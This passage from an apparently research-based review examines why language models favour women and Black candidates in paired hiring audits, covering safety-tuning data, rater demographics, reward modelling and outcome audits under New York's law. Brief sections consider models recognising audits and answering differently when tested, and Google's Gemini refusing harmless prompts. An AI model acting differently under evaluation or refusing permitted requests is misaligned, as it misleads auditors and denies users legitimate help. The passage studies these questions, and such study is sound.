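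Gender came up in 5.8% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The difference was larger for examples about how a group is treated, where disability had 22% fewer than gender and 33% fewer than race. For examples arguing for equal standing, disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race. Wang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance helps explain why post-training raised the chances of women and Black candidates but not of disabled candidates.

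This is a correlation across three groups in one model family. Disability could also come last in the pretraining text or in other parts of post-training, which would produce the same pattern. The order of the other two groups doesn't fit the safety-tuning explanation well. The safety data contains more arguments for racial equality than for gender equality, yet across the ten pairs post-training raised the preference for women more.

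The disability penalty grew less than the weights on qualifications. If it had grown as much, it would have reached between 0.12 and 0.16, but it reached only 0.087. The penalty therefore shrank relative to those weights, so there may be no relative increase for the lack of safety examples to explain.

### Following the preference through the layers

Wang and colleagues also measured where the preference builds up inside the model. They gave Olmo-3-32B two résumés from non-disabled White men, then changed one label on the first résumé, for example from male to female. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last word of the prompt, with the original label (**h**) and with the changed one (**h′**). They then calculated

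effect = (**h′** − **h**) · (**w₁** − **w₂**)

where **w₁** and **w₂** are the lists of numbers that the model uses to score the answers "1" and "2". A positive effect means that the new label moved the model towards the first candidate. They averaged this over 1,770 pairs of résumés and subtracted the base model's result from the post-trained model's.

In the early layers, the difference was close to zero for all three groups. By the last layer, it was +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates, and −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disabled candidates was slightly positive (+0.049) but still the smallest of the three. It was also the smallest in Olmo-3-7B and in a much larger Qwen model.

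The measurement does little to identify what caused the preference. The model computes its answer directly from the last layer, so a positive value there mostly just confirms that the model has come to favour the group. Values at earlier layers show when the preference emerges as the model processes a prompt, but not which training examples produced it.

### Which stage of training changes the model?

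Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model after each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers that a program can check. The safety examples that Wang and colleagues analysed come from the supervised fine-tuning stage.

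If those examples taught the model to favour Black candidates, the preference should appear or grow during fine-tuning. But Bone and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model favoured Black candidates by 2.0 points and that fine-tuning removed this preference. The preference for women was 2.6 points both before and after fine-tuning. Neither result changed much in the later stages. The safety examples therefore don't seem to have taught the model a general preference for Black candidates, but they could still have taught it to respond to a stated race, since Bone and colleagues signalled race through names.

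Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a larger change in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, but on a different task. They asked each version of the model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Another model then classified the worker in each story as a man or a woman. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

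Here too, the base model already leaned towards women. In nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked, it portrayed workers as women more often than expected from US employment figures. The fine-tuning data doesn't explain the further rise. In that data, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly in connection with men.

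Some of the jump after fine-tuning may come from a difference in prompts. The researchers had the base model continue a first-person description but told the later versions to write a story. Imagining a woman in a job is also a different task from hiring her, which may be why the two Olmo studies disagree.

Both attempts to find a cause in Olmo's data examined only the fine-tuning examples. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), which tracks how strongly Olmo models prefer harmless options, gives a reason to examine preference training too. In one 32-billion-parameter version, this preference stayed flat through fine-tuning and jumped during preference training, when the model learned from ranked chat answers. In a sister model, which learned from ranked reasoning instead, the preference barely changed at any stage.

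A search of the data can also miss a real cause. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo-3-7B's fine-tuning data for the sources of 1,590 arbitrary preferences and could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. A preference may come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little, and a count of words or topics would not reveal that.

### When a developer named the cause

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said that the company's tuning had gone too far.

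Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not return only one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that this tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a group or a historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. According to Raghavan, these two problems led the model to "overcompensate in some cases, and be over-conservative in others".

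The case makes it plausible that a commercial AI product can be overcorrected. Google identified both the correction and the fact that it went too far, and said it had not intended the result. Raghavan does not say how the tuning worked, so it may have changed the prompts the model received rather than the model itself.

The case is weaker evidence about hiring. Google deliberately made the feature vary people's ethnicity, but mistakenly applied this too widely. Users could also see the mistake in a single image, whereas a hiring preference of a few points appears only over thousands of decisions. No developer has given a comparable explanation for the hiring results, and studies of base models suggest the preference often existed before any safety tuning.

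### Could the models be inferring ability?

A model might favour a woman over a man with the same record because it treats her record as a sign of greater ability. If women face more obstacles at work, an employer could reason that a woman who has reached the same position as a man is probably more capable. Economists have found this pattern in some human decisions, and a language model could have learned it from text about such decisions.

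Wang and colleagues found some evidence that safety tuning causes the preference. In the post-trained models, a one-standard-deviation increase in general skills added 0.192 to the log odds of choosing a non-disabled White man. It added a further 0.129 for women, 0.118 for Black candidates and 0.138 for disabled candidates. The base models already showed an additional increase for all three groups, and post-training enlarged it.

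Other results fit less well. Grades are also a sign of ability, but the models gave women and Black candidates no significant extra credit for them. Disabled candidates got the largest premium for skills but were still at a disadvantage overall.

Candidates without work experience offer another test because their résumés contained no information about general skills, which appeared only in descriptions of past jobs. For these candidates, the preference for women fell from 0.136 to 0.096, while the smaller drop for Black candidates was not significant. About 70% of the preference for women remained without the evidence that had given them the largest premium, so inference may account for part of the preference, but probably not most of it.

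### Norms in the pretraining text

The base models' results suggest more directly that the preference comes from pretraining. Pretraining text includes job advertisements that encourage women and minorities to apply, company diversity policies, and arguments against discrimination. A model could learn from these that employers want to hire women and minorities, even if other pretraining text contains ordinary stereotypes.

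This explains why most base models in Bone and colleagues' study already favoured women, and why post-training often strengthened a preference without changing its direction. Vo and colleagues found something similar with arbitrary choices. When the fine-tuned model preferred the same answer across different wordings of the question, that answer was more likely to match the base model's.

Pretraining does not explain everything. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 learned a bias against Black candidates in pretraining, and post-training removed it. Recent pretraining text also contains a lot of writing by earlier chatbots, so a new base model may have picked up preferences that safety tuning first produced in an older model. If so, the base model's preferences do not reflect only what people wrote.

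### Did developers intend it?

A developer might also want this result, or at least accept it. A model that rejects Black applicants is likely to cause a public scandal, while a small preference in their favour may go unnoticed. A company concerned mainly with its reputation could accept that preference to reduce the risk of the opposite bias.

There is little evidence that developers intend the preference. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published the preferences they found in their own company's model and looked for ways to remove them. Employers who use these models can also face legal trouble for discrimination in either direction, so developers have a commercial reason to want equal treatment.

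One-sided testing is a more likely explanation. If a developer checks only whether a model disadvantages women and minorities, and keeps training until it passes, the checks would miss a bias in their favour. That preference could then survive or grow without anyone having chosen it. Outsiders would need to see the company's internal tests and training instructions to know whether this happened.

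### Do the models recognise the test?

A model might also detect that an audit is artificial and give the answer that seems most acceptable. Wang and colleagues' résumés could make this more likely because they list personal details in a separate block. If detection were the main cause, the preference should shrink as a test becomes more like real hiring, but Karvonen and Marks found that it usually grew when they added realistic details. The preference for women also appears in tests that use only names, so detection is unlikely to explain most of it.

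### The missing experiment

None of these studies retrained the model without the safety data, but Olmo's open data makes this possible. A researcher could fine-tune the same base model once on the full data and once without the safety examples that mention gender, race or disability. By Wang and colleagues' counts, there are at most about 17,000 of these, or 0.8% of the fine-tuning set. A third version could leave out an equal number of other safety examples instead, to show whether any change came from the subject of the missing examples or just from having less safety data. The researcher would need to filter the preference data in the same way. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because the expected differences are only a point or two.

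This design would also avoid comparing a competent model with one that answers almost at random. All the versions would follow instructions and should give similar weight to qualifications, so a difference in how they treated women or Black candidates would be much easier to interpret. If the preference disappeared only when the identity-related examples were missing, safety tuning would be the cause. The preference would count as overcorrection only if the version trained without those examples favoured men or White candidates. If that version treated the groups equally, the safety data would have created a preference where there had been no bias to correct.

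## Do the people who rate training data cause it?

The other main explanation for counter-stereotypical preferences is that models learn the leanings of their raters. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that raters' preferences may differ somewhat from those of the median US voter, and that raters may have scored some outputs more highly as a result.

For raters to cause a hiring preference, they would have to differ from the public in ways that affect how they judge answers. That difference would have to persist despite the company's written guidelines and its method of combining ratings. The model would then have to learn it and apply it to choices between job candidates, a task the raters may never have seen.

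The raters' own views are also separate from the policy a company tells them to apply. If the guidelines tell raters to score answers that support minorities more highly, raters of any political view could produce a model that favours minorities. Rewriting the guidelines could change such a model much more than recruiting different raters would.

### Who are the raters?

Companies seldom publish details about the people who rate their training data, and the detailed figures available are several years old. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey included in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic surveyed its early raters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and separated general workers from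 the "select" workers who got its high-priority tasks.

| Rater group | Replies | Women | White | Black | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | 44% | 32% | 11% | 89% |
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 | 52% | 82% | 9% | 64% |
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 | 46% | 68% | 4% | 71% |

More than half of the OpenAI respondents were Southeast Asian, and only 17% were American. Two years earlier, the raters in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American. Google's US safety raters for LaMDA, an early chatbot, were 41% White and 27% Black, according to *LaMDA* (2022). These groups differ too much to treat "the raters" as a single population.

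Neither the InstructGPT survey nor Anthropic's covered raters' politics, the trait that matters most for a comparison with the median voter. Academic studies give some indirect evidence. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Anthropic also used. They screened for political diversity, but their sample was still 59% liberal and 29% conservative. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues aimed for political balance on another platform and also got too few conservatives. A company that recruited US raters this way without checking their politics would probably get a liberal-leaning group.

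A survey of raters can also misrepresent the data, because some raters do far more work than others. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. The views of those 20 would matter much more than the average view of everyone who answered the survey.

### Do different groups judge text differently?

Sap and colleagues asked participants to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were anti-Black, including one in which the writer said they didn't like Black doctors. Conservatives rated these five posts as less racist than liberals did. The correlation between conservatism and the rating was −0.44, so politics accounted for about 19% of the variation between raters (the square of the correlation). Scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated more strongly with the rating, at −0.57.

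The rater's own race mattered much less. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Ratings from a mostly White group could therefore still train a model to be very careful about racism.

A second study by Sap and colleagues was closer to ordinary data collection. It had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of the anti-Black posts, but politics, gender and race no longer had a significant effect.

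Ali and colleagues studied a task closer to the work that raters do for AI companies, asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. The model had no safety filtering, so many of its answers were objectionable. Men found the answers less toxic and less stereotypically biased than women did. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on either measure, although conservatives rated the answers as more sensitive and emotionally aware. Political differences in how people rate openly racist posts may therefore not appear in the milder cases that a company's raters often see.

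People in the same group also disagree with each other a lot. For toxicity ratings, Ali and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A rater's politics is therefore a poor guide to how they will judge a particular answer.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that datasets and models for judging hate speech and social acceptability matched the views of Western, White, college-educated and younger people most closely. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 US raters judged the same 350 chatbot conversations for harm, unfair bias and other problems. Latino raters agreed with one another more than raters in other racial groups did. The researchers balanced the group by race and age but not by politics, so their data can't directly test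 the conjecture about voters.

### How majority voting can erase a minority

A company usually has to combine several people's ratings of the same answer. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer X and 30% prefer answer Y. If the company keeps every rating, 30% of its training labels favour Y. If it asks three random raters and keeps only the majority's choice, Y wins when at least two of the three come from the minority:

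3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The minority's share of the labels falls from 30% to about 22%. With five raters it falls to 16%, and if 100 raters judge every pair of answers, Y never wins. Aroyo and colleagues note that most such tasks use three to five raters, so in a typical dataset the minority's share would shrink but not disappear.

Majority voting therefore makes a group of raters look more united than it is. This could strengthen the effect of raters' politics, because a group with a modest liberal majority could produce almost the same labels as one made up entirely of liberals. A company could also recruit many more conservatives and see little change in the labels, as long as conservatives remained a minority. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that everyone in a camp always votes the same way.

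### How guidelines can override everyone

Suppose a user asks whether to hire a woman or an equally qualified man, and raters choose among an answer that recommends the woman, one that recommends the man, and one that calls it a tie. Without guidelines, 70 of 100 raters would choose the woman, 30 would choose the man, and none would choose the tie. But the company's guidelines require them to prefer answers that ignore gender. If everyone complies, all 100 choose the tie.

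If 100 raters lean 70 to 30 towards the woman and 80% of each side follows guidelines to choose a tie, 14 raters choose the woman, 6 choose the man and 80 choose the tie. Replacing them with raters who lean 70 to 30 towards the man would lower the woman's total from 14 to 6. Without the guidelines, it would fall from 70 to 30, so the guidelines cut the effect of the raters' own views to a fifth.

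Guidelines can also create a preference. If they required raters to favour under-represented groups and everyone complied, all 100 would choose the woman, including the 30 who disagreed.

Guidelines have varied in how much they leave to the rater's judgment. OpenAI's instructions for judging InstructGPT's final answers defined harmlessness partly as not denigrating members of certain groups and not using biased language against a particular group. Neither rule determines whom to recommend when two applicants are equally good. Anthropic largely let its early raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, so their own views could affect the data more.

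Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. OpenAI's raters, who had detailed instructions and had passed a screening test, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This difference is weak evidence that instructions and screening reduce disagreement, because the tasks were different and a separate OpenAI group that had not gone through the screening agreed even more often, at about 77%.

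The choice of prompts is another company policy that could matter more than who the raters are. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid people to provoke its models into bad behaviour, and reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attempts by topic. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics. If most of these attempts targeted women and minorities, even a representative group of raters would give the model far more lessons about not demeaning those groups than about not demeaning men or White people. Tamkin and colleagues also conjectured that the model had overgeneralised from prompts of this kind, which would not require unusual raters.

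### What the model learns from the ratings

Many companies use ratings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts how much raters will like it. In the method that OpenAI used, the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

r(X) − r(Y) = log [P(X preferred) / P(Y preferred)]

If 55% of raters prefer X, the difference is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The company then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. InstructGPT's penalty had a weight of 0.02. In theory, the ideal solution changes the language model's log odds of giving X rather than Y by

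[r(X) − r(Y)] / 0.02 = 0.2 / 0.02 = 10

A language model that started with no preference between the two answers would then choose X more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well before this point, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters could become a strong one in the model.

The InstructGPT study also tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of raters it wasn't trained on. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the fifth. Most of what they learned therefore applied to other raters, though some of it was specific to the raters they were trained on. But all the raters came through the same two vendors, so the test can't show how well a reward model trained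 on liberals' ratings would predict conservatives' choices.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues tested this more directly by training separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Every group saw the same prompts and answers, and the two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. They repeated the experiment with seven models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

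Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' (by 0.049), and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher on it than those trained on Black participants' (by 0.046). All three differences were statistically significant.

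In each comparison, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. White participants, for example, had rated the original answers as much less emotionally aware than Black participants had. A likely explanation is that harsher ratings push a model further from its original behaviour. If the same holds for racism, liberal raters would make a model more reluctant to insult Black people, but that wouldn't necessarily make it prefer a Black applicant to an equally qualified White one.

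Who rated the data had a small effect compared with some technical choices. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on majority votes reduced it by 0.158. That difference is more than twice as large as the one between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples as keeping one vote per answer, which could explain part of the difference between the two methods. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one label per answer, reduced toxicity by 0.229.

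These experiments compared extreme cases, such as all-liberal and all-conservative groups. If the effect is proportional to the mix, replacing a group that is two-thirds liberal with an evenly split one would change emotional awareness by about 0.008.

The effects also did not spread from one quality to another. A model trained on women's toxicity ratings showed no significant change in emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity. Hiring has less in common with either quality than the two have with each other, so the results give little reason to expect a large effect on hiring decisions. They can't rule out a small one, which may be enough to explain gaps of a percentage point or less.

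### Has anyone tested the effect on hiring?

No published study appears to have varied the group of raters and then given the resulting models a paired hiring test. The claim that raters' views cause counter-stereotypical preferences in hiring therefore has no direct experimental support.

Researchers already have some of the data needed to test whether raters cause these preferences. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback from 1,500 people, including samples that match the US and UK populations, and links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the ratings reflect their own views. Researchers could train copies of one base model on ratings from different groups and audit each copy.

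To separate the effect of raters' views from that of company policy, the researcher would also need new ratings from people who had followed guidelines. In a simple design, the researcher would recruit two groups of raters with different politics and tell half of each group to ignore race and gender. If the groups produced different hiring gaps only without that instruction, raters' views would matter only where company policy let them influence ratings.

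If about 10% of pairs get a split decision, the audit would need roughly 16,000 pairs per model to reliably detect a one-point difference between two models' gaps. The researcher would also have to train several copies of the model for each condition.

### Evidence against a large role

The strongest evidence against raters as the main cause is that most of the base models Bone and colleagues tested favoured women before any rater had judged their answers. Raters could still have strengthened that preference, or kept post-training from removing it.

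Human raters also do less of the rating than they once did. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a set of principles and a model uses them to judge answers. The staff who write the principles then have more influence than any crowdworker over whose views the model learns.

Olmo 3's safety data draws largely on material that models wrote or labelled. Wang and colleagues list three sources for it, including a dataset called WildGuardMix. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the dataset's training set as 86,759 items made up of synthetic prompts, real conversations between users and chatbots, and text written by human annotators. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), GPT-4 labelled the training set, and people labelled only the smaller test set. Human raters' views could still have influenced Olmo 3 indirectly, because GPT-4 had learned from human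 feedback.

The Chinese models tested by Wang and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues also favoured women. Chinese developers rarely disclose who their raters are, but if those raters are mainly Chinese, the politics of American raters can't have affected these models directly.

Not every Chinese model fits the pattern. In Bone and colleagues' study, the base version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 favoured Black candidates and women by about 3 percentage points each, and both preferences disappeared after post-training. These preferences must have come from pretraining, and any human ratings used in post-training did not preserve them.

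The similarity between Chinese and American models doesn't completely rule out American raters as the original source. If raters taught one company's model a preference, other models trained on its answers could pick it up.

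## Can a group be favoured in tests and still be selected less often?

Yes. A paired test changes only the group signal, while an outcome audit compares the shares of real applicants selected from each group. Average qualifications usually differ between groups of real applicants, so a model can favour a group at every level of qualification and still select a smaller share of its members.

### A worked example

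Suppose a model screens applicants for a job and gives a lot of weight to a credential, such as a professional licence.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who hold the credential | 50% | 30% |
| Pass rate with the credential | 60% | 63% |
| Pass rate without it | 10% | 11% |
| Overall pass rate | 35% | 26.6% |

The overall rates are weighted averages:

A: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

B: 0.3 × 63% + 0.7 × 11% = 26.6%

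If the small differences within each row of pass rates come entirely from the group signal, an auditor who changed the signal on group A's files to B would see the pass rate rise from 35% to 37%. This paired test would show a 2-point preference for group B. An outcome audit would instead compare group B's overall pass rate of 26.6% with group A's 35%, which gives group B an impact ratio of 0.76.

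Both reports are correct. Group B's shortfall of 8.4 points combines two effects:

−8.4 = 2.0 − 10.4

Changing the group signal on A's files adds 2 points, and giving those applicants B's rate of credentials subtracts 10.4. The paired test measures only the effect of the signal, while the outcome audit measures the sum of both effects.

If the developer removed the preference, so that group B passed at the same rate as group A at each level, B's overall rate would fall to 25% and the impact ratio to 0.71. Making the model neutral in the paired test would therefore worsen its result in the outcome audit. Giving the credential less weight would raise the ratio, but whether that makes sense depends on how well the credential predicts good work, which neither audit measures.

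### The four-fifths mark and New York's law

US guidelines from 1978 treat an impact ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a selection procedure below that ratio as presumptively suspect. The difference in selection rates should also be statistically significant. In the worked example, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level with 100 applicants from each group, and the auditor would need about 230 from each.

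The mark is too coarse to detect most preferences found in paired tests. On group A's files, the 2-point preference gives a ratio of 35/37, or 0.95, and most of the gaps Gao and colleagues measured were smaller than 2 points.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outcome figures from employers who use automated hiring tools. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer can't use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates by race or ethnicity and by sex, and the city's *Bias Audit* rule also requires an impact ratio for each category.

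Gaebler and colleagues note that the law does not require employers to act if an audit finds a disparity, and that employers decide whether the law covers them. Only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

The city's rules also define "test data" as audit data that is not historical. If an auditor built that data from identical files with different names, the resulting impact ratio would be a paired-test result. In the worked example, it could show group B ahead while the ratio for the employer's real applicants from group B fell below the four-fifths mark.

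### Both audits on the same applicants

Gaebler and colleagues also calculated impact ratios for their 801 real applicants for teaching jobs, using GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications. When only the top rating of 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants passed more often, and men and women passed at nearly equal rates. With a cutoff of 3, pass rates differed little by race or gender.

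These estimates were imprecise, and unlike the paired test on the same applications, they could not separate a preference in the model from a difference in qualifications.

The paired test misses disparities that come from the rest of the application. If a developer removes names and pronouns before the model reads the application, a test that swaps them will find no effect. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little.

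Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure the separate effects. They built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations, using US statistics so that education, experience, names and home states varied between groups roughly as they do among real workers. Language models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimated how much of each group difference in scores came through qualifications, how much through names and addresses, and how much was a direct effect of gender or race.

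In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but cancelled out, so an outcome audit would have found no disparity. The estimates of direct effects are less convincing. In 80 of the combinations, the résumés did not state gender or race, yet the researchers found a direct effect in 49 of them. A model could have inferred the person's group only from other résumé details, so some of this "direct" effect probably came through names or other clues that the statistical method did not fully capture.

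### How totals can hide a shortfall

Outcome data from hiring tools in use is rare. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, whose tool scores applicants on how they play online games. The tool is not a language model and does not read résumés or names. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the relevant role from that of random people in its database. Some positions shared a classifier.

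The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

The result changed when the researchers examined each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, after a correction for testing many positions. These positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications. Only 0.5% of positions showed such a shortfall for White applicants.

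An invented example shows how a total can hide this. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. A tool recommends 70% of Black applicants and 55% of White applicants for the warehouse jobs, but 35% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants for the finance jobs. Both groups have an overall rate of 52.5%, yet the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.70.

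Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should calculate the ratio for each position, because US guidelines define discrimination job by job. They point out that New York's official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions as often as applicants from the most-selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

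About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the study probably misses some affected positions. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether better predictions of job performance would have removed the racial shortfalls that the tool produced.

### Language models and real applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, a matching system made by the hiring-software company Eightfold. All four authors work for Eightfold, so they have a commercial interest in the result, which favoured Match Score.

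They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and removed names and other personal details from the résumés. A candidate passed if their score was at or above the model's median. The table shows pass rates for Match Score and two of the language models.

| Group | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Match Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 68.4% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Men | 68.2% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
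| Asian | 76.6% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| White | 68.5% | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Hispanic | 71.7% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| Black | 65.9% | 53.7% | 66.3% |
| Native American | 59.3% | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Lowest racial impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Eight of the nine language models had a racial impact ratio below 0.8. The low ratios for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick compare Native American applicants with Asian ones, so they don't show a reversal of the paired tests. The ratio of Black to White pass rates was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o had favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's realistic paired test, but here the names were removed, so any preference based on them could not affect the result.

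Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias in the language models. Pass rates alone can't establish this, because the groups may have applied for different jobs or had different experience. The comparison with Match Score is more informative, because Match Score scored the same candidates more evenly and was also better at predicting who would succeed. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, it ranked the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with at most 77% for the language models.

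However, success here meant reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. If employers saw Match Score's ratings before deciding, its measured accuracy is partly circular. The cutoffs also differed in practice. GPT-4o passed about 68% of candidates and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%, and a more lenient cutoff tends to bring impact ratios closer to 1.

### Do people follow the model?

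A model's preference may matter less if a person makes the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this at the University of Washington in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

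Participants therefore had to choose either both White candidates and one of the others, or one White candidate and both of the others. The table shows how often they chose both White candidates, depending on the simulated AI recommendations they saw.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
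| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed recommendations that favoured non-White candidates about as closely as those that favoured White candidates. The recommendations influenced even participants who considered them low quality. For high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both White candidates when only non-White candidates were recommended than when they saw no recommendations.

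People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when an extreme bias matched racial stereotypes about job status, but by 49% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar biases more easily. If so, human reviewers may be particularly bad at catching a counter-stereotypical preference.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI, because the candidates were nearly equal and the participants had little time and no real vacancy to fill. The AI's biases were also much larger than the gaps of a few points found in most hiring audits. The results suggest that people would carry a small AI preference into their own choices, but not that they would turn it into a large one.

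### When many employers share a preference

Different employers can have different biases, as Kline and colleagues found for gender, so an applicant who loses out at one company may do better at the next. This is less likely if the companies use the same model or similar ones.

Suppose a screening process rejects 50% of group A and 52% of group B. If five employers decide independently, 3.1% of A and 3.8% of B will get no interview from any of them. If all five use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, those figures rise to 50% and 52%. The difference between the groups grows from 0.7 to 2 percentage points, but the larger change is that about half of each group now gets no interview.

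Bone and colleagues measured a milder version of this with their ten pairs of base and post-trained models. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the candidate's rival more than half the time. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, this would happen to about 1% of candidates. It happened to 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

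Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about who was better qualified. After post-training, the average correlation between two models' overall assessments of candidates rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Shared biases still affected who was excluded. The exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for the older candidates and 14.5% for the younger ones, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. New York's required categories do not include age, so an employer could comply with the city's rule without measuring the largest of these differences.

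The 17.3% figure does not predict how many people will be unable to find work, because each candidate faced the same single rival in all ten models' decisions. Real applicants apply for different jobs and face different competitors.

In the pymetrics records of real applications, 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendations from the tool, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation of broader job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

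The researchers found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' data on 108 employers, and suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data comes from relying on one vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even employers who judged independently would tend to reject the same weak candidates, which may explain some of the excess.

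## Is a preference for a disadvantaged group a harm?

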